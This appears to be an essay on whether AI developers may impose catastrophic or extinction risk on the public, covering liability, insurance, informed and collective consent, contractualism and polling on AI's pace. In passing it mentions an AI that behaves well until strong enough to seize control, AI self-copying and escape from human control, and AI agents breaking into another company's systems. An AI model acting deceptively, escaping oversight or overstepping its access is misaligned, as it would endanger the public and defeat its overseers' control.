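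Liability law normally makes companies careful by requiring them to pay for the harm they cause. It works less well when the harm could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a company worth $965 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is under $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to that amount on preventing the disaster. If the disaster killed everyone, no court would remain to collect damages.

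Insurance can help with smaller accidents. An insurer that expects to pay claims can charge careless companies more, or refuse to cover them. Competition also helps, because customers avoid unreliable products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that competition should encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident, but argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading developers have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. Insurers would neglect the risk of human extinction too, because they would never have to pay a claim for it.

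*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that well-designed liability can deter unsafe releases even when the risk is existential. A misaligned system could cause a small disaster or a total one, and a company cannot know in advance which it will be. If the company holds back a doubtful system for fear of paying for a small disaster, it also prevents the total one. This argument is plausible where the same fault would cause either disaster, but less convincing for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control, because such a system might never cause a small disaster.

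The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts could make companies pay more for accidents that might have been far worse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the direct damage was small. If a court judged that one such incident in 10,000 would end in $100 trillion of damage, it could add $10 billion to the damages the company owed. This would give the company a reason to prevent the worst outcome while damages could still be paid, but the court would have to estimate a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

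## May a few people take this risk for everyone?

A surgeon who thinks an operation's likely benefits outweigh its risks may recommend it, but may not perform it without the patient's consent. If the patient refuses, the surgeon may not operate, even if every colleague thinks the refusal is foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this gives one person without medical training a veto over many experts.

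In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patients are all eight billion people now alive, and nobody has asked for their consent. Doctors may treat an unconscious accident victim who would die before anyone could ask, but humanity has plenty of time to be asked. In Bostrom's basic model, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting more than nine years.

Expected value leaves out who faces a danger and whether they agreed to it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so expected value favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to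 him and infringe his rights.

### The taxi and the atomic bomb

Häggström's 2025 paper on the ethics of risking everything opens with a family in a taxi. A bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. A passenger with 40 years left to live would give up almost five months of expected life to save five minutes, so the family declines.

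Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's model GPT-5. Unlike the people affected by Altman's decision, the passengers know the odds and are asked for permission, and far fewer lives are at stake in the taxi. Häggström thinks all three differences mean that Altman should be even more careful than the driver. He seems right about the unknown odds and the missing permission. It is less clear that the higher stakes call for more care, because the possible benefits of AI are also vastly larger than five minutes. Some passengers might accept a 1% risk for a cure for cancer, but they would still expect the driver to ask.

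Häggström finds one earlier case of people risking everyone's lives, the first atomic test in July 1945. Physicists had not fully ruled out that the test would ignite the atmosphere, and their report called for further work. He compares this to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which also called for further research. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and published the report when it released the model.

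The physicists' report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so its closing caution does not show what the project's leaders had read when they went ahead. But they knew about the worry and asked nobody outside the project. Wartime secrecy made it impossible to consult the public. AI companies do not have that excuse, since their chief executives describe their plans in public essays.

The atmosphere did not ignite, but that doesn't make the decision right. Hansson gives the example of an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, she was lucky, and few people would say she acted well. Likewise, the safe release of earlier AI models is some evidence about the danger, but it cannot show that the companies were entitled to take the risk.

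### Why nobody can ask everyone

Asveld (2006) explains in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that doctors adopted informed consent to protect patients' control over their own lives, and that others have since proposed it for technological risks. This standard is hard to apply because almost everything people do puts somebody else at risk. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

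Hansson points out that if everyone had a veto, any resident could stop strangers from driving through town, and the strangers could stop the resident from heating a house with coal. A natural solution is to ignore very small risks, but it is hard to say how small a risk must be to ignore it. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that people who believe in strong property rights consider it wrong to steal even a pin. If no harm is too small to violate a right, there is no obvious reason why some probability of harm should be too small.

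However, people without a veto have not given informed consent. Häggström quotes Hansson's later objection that any weaker rule "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A project that affects everyone must therefore stop at the first refusal or go ahead without some people's consent.

Häggström's closest comparison is geoengineering, which Pak-Hang Wong discussed in a 2016 paper on consent. A country could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might change rainfall on other continents, and nobody there could opt out. But if the country did nothing, people would suffer from warming it could have prevented. AI raises a harder version of this problem because nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped human control, whereas a country can stop spraying, even if temperatures then rise quickly.

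Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent, given democratically. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed, and he saw neither in 2025. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent and asks for the agreement of at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

Collective consent can work on a small scale. Swedish municipalities can veto a nuclear waste store on their land, and in 2020 the council of Östhammar accepted one by 38 votes to 7. Residents who disagreed could at least move away. If 60% of humanity agreed to a launch, more than three billion people would face a risk they had not accepted and could not move away from. No institution could hold such a vote. The United Nations counts votes by country rather than by person, and many of its members' governments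 have never won a free election.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson looks for a rule between giving everyone a veto and simply adding up benefits and risks. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, then corrects a series of simpler rules to work out when something else can override that right.

| Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if | Problem |
|---|---|
| the benefits to anyone outweigh it | others can exploit her |
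| the benefits to her outweigh it | she could stop strangers from driving |
| she benefits from a system in which several people run the same risk | people cannot exchange different kinds of risk |
| she benefits from a social system of risk-taking | some may do all the dangerous work for almost no gain |
| she benefits from an *equitable* social system of risk-taking | Hansson's proposal |

Driving can meet the last condition, because two drivers endanger each other and both benefit from driving. The exchange can also be indirect. A factory may pollute the air of someone who doesn't use its products, while that person uses goods from another factory that pollutes someone else's air.

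Advanced AI does not currently meet Hansson's condition. Bostrom and colleagues describe a girl in an Azerbaijani village, who does not expose AI developers to any danger comparable to the one they expose her to. They could give her medicines in return, since Hansson does not require her benefit to come from the activity that endangers her. But she would need a fair and reliable share of AI's gains, and no existing promise guarantees her one. Hansson's rule also requires developers to justify exposing this particular girl, so showing that the world as a whole would gain is not enough.

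The rule is less demanding than a veto, and AI could meet it if the risk were low enough and an enforceable agreement spread the benefits fairly. But the rule fits ordinary accidents better than extinction. When a car injures someone, the driver's insurer can pay, and the town can lower the speed limit. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, people often treat compensation as necessary to justify risky activities. Extinction would leave no one to compensate and would end the system of exchange.

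### Judging a risk beforehand or by its results

According to contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. Contractualists compare the strongest individual objection to each option and do not add up smaller objections from many people. Curing one person's fatal illness therefore takes priority over curing any number of headaches. Contractualists disagree about how this applies when nobody yet knows who will be harmed.

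*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the dispute with an example from Johann Frick's 2015 paper on social risk. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die.

Frick takes the *ex ante* view, which judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. On this view, doctors should choose the second, because they can tell every child that it was the better bet for them. On the *ex post* view, which looks at how people actually fare, doctors should choose the first, because the second will almost certainly leave some child dead, and that child has a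 stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

The ex ante view gives advocates of abundance their best argument for going ahead without asking people first. In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch with a 10% risk of extinction raises each person's life expectancy from 40 years to 1,260, so developers could tell each person that the launch was in that person's interest. But Frick's argument is this straightforward only if one option is best for everyone, and people of different ages do better with different launch dates.

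Suppose a launch today has a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. A 30-year-old has a 50% chance of reaching the longer life if the launch happens today, and about 89% if it happens in 22 years. A patient with a few weeks to live has a 50% chance today and none later. Waiting lowers the patient's chance by 50 percentage points, while launching today lowers the 30-year-old's by only 39. If only the strongest individual complaint counts, people should launch at once, even if billions would rather wait. Few people would accept that a single dying patient could justify that risk, which suggests that the number of people affected must also matter.

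Rüger raises a different objection. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or injure the other 25, lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists should spare her and accept the injuries. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of dying if the villain chooses to kill. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 with the killing and 9.52 with the injuries, so the ex ante view favours the killing. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should matter. The ex ante view could likewise make a launch that enriched most people and ruined a few look fair, as long as nobody knew who the few would be.

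A strict ex post view, which judges a risk by its results, has problems too. It would rule out much of what makes modern life possible, because large bridges and airlines will almost certainly kill somebody eventually. It also has trouble explaining why extinction is so bad. A child who dies in a failed AI launch and a child who dies of a disease that AI could have cured have equally strong complaints, and on this view the other eight billion deaths from the launch can at most break the tie.

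*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, on which a complaint is weaker only if the harm is objectively unlikely, not if it only seems unlikely because people are ignorant. Suppose a hidden flaw makes it certain that a new AI system will kill everyone, though its developers put the risk at 10%. On this view, everyone has a full complaint against the launch. That seems right, but the view gives little guidance to developers who don't know whether the flaw exists.

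### Do advocates need consent?

Some defenders might say that everyone would agree to a launch on reflection. Hansson's *Risk* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes the best-known versions of this idea, in which people choose the rules of a society before they know their own place in it. John Rawls expected them to make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi expected them to maximise expected value. Harsanyi's people would accept a 90% chance of a 1,400-year life and a 10% chance of extinction. Rawls's people would compare dying in a failed launch with dying young of a disease that AI could have cured, and might find the two equally bad. Hansson concludes that hypothetical consent cannot settle such questions, because people who reason differently about risk would agree to different things. Hypothetical consent also doesn't override an actual refusal,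 which is why a surgeon can't operate on someone who has refused just because a reasonable patient would have said yes.

Advocates can also reply that nobody asked the public's permission for cars or electricity. Häggström accepts that individual vetoes would have halted the progress that made people rich. The risks were not always small either. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people each year, according to the World Health Organization, or roughly one in fifty of all deaths. For any one person, a 2% risk of extinction is therefore about as large as the lifetime risk of dying in a crash. But cars spread gradually, and as the deaths mounted, voters and their governments introduced speed limits, driving tests and seat belts. People consented to cars late and bit by bit, but they could have withdrawn their consent, which would be impossible after extinction.

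The strongest reply is that a ban on AI would also impose deaths on people who never agreed to it. Hansson's right protects people only from risks that others create, so it doesn't cover disease. But a government that blocks a cure is acting, and it owes a justification to the people who needed that cure.

But a dying patient may be entitled to try an untested drug without being entitled to release an untested virus that might cure the disease or kill the neighbours. This reply therefore does little to justify launching AI without consent. It does show that opponents of AI cannot demand unanimity, because a permanent ban would not have unanimous support either. A ban would also need public approval. Some institution has to make a decision that binds people who disagree, so it is important to know what the public wants.

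### What the public says

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full answers. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from 17 to 23 February.

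| Speed of AI development | Pew Research Center, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| too fast | 63% | 64% |
| about right | 19% | 27% |
| too slow | 2% | 8% |
| not sure | 16% | – |

The polls do not show whether concern rose or fell between February and September, because their questions differed. Among people who gave a definite answer in the earlier poll, by Pew, 75% thought AI was moving too fast, a larger share than in the later poll.

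In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. About 64% said nobody should build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the institute concludes that people see AI's general promise but are wary of systems that would compete with top human experts.

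In October 2025, the institute also published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition requires collective consent, but the statement does not specify how large a majority would be enough, or in which countries.

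Worry about AI does not always become a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. These voters may not fully believe their answer, or they may think politicians can do nothing about the risk. Either way, elections have not yet given them the informed choice that Häggström wants.

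### What a poll can authorise

Polls are good evidence that AI companies lack the public's consent to go as fast as they can, but much weaker evidence of what people would agree to. Someone who says that AI is developing "too fast" may want a month of testing or a permanent ban. None of these results shows how much risk of extinction people would accept in return for a cure for cancer or an end to ageing. Häggström expects the average person to find such a question absurd, but that is a guess.

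Survey answers also depend on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%. The median among 1,321 AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 was 5%. People who chose to attend the event were probably more worried than most, so their answers are not a good guide to what the public thinks.

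Even a perfect American poll would leave out about 96% of humanity. Its participants would also answer a question someone else had written, with no chance to propose a third option or hear the evidence. A legislature, by contrast, can question experts, change a proposal, protect minorities and reverse its decision later, and voters can remove its members.

However, Americans disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted careful development, but 28% would leave oversight to the technology industry, 26% to state governments, 24% to Congress and 11% to the president. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.
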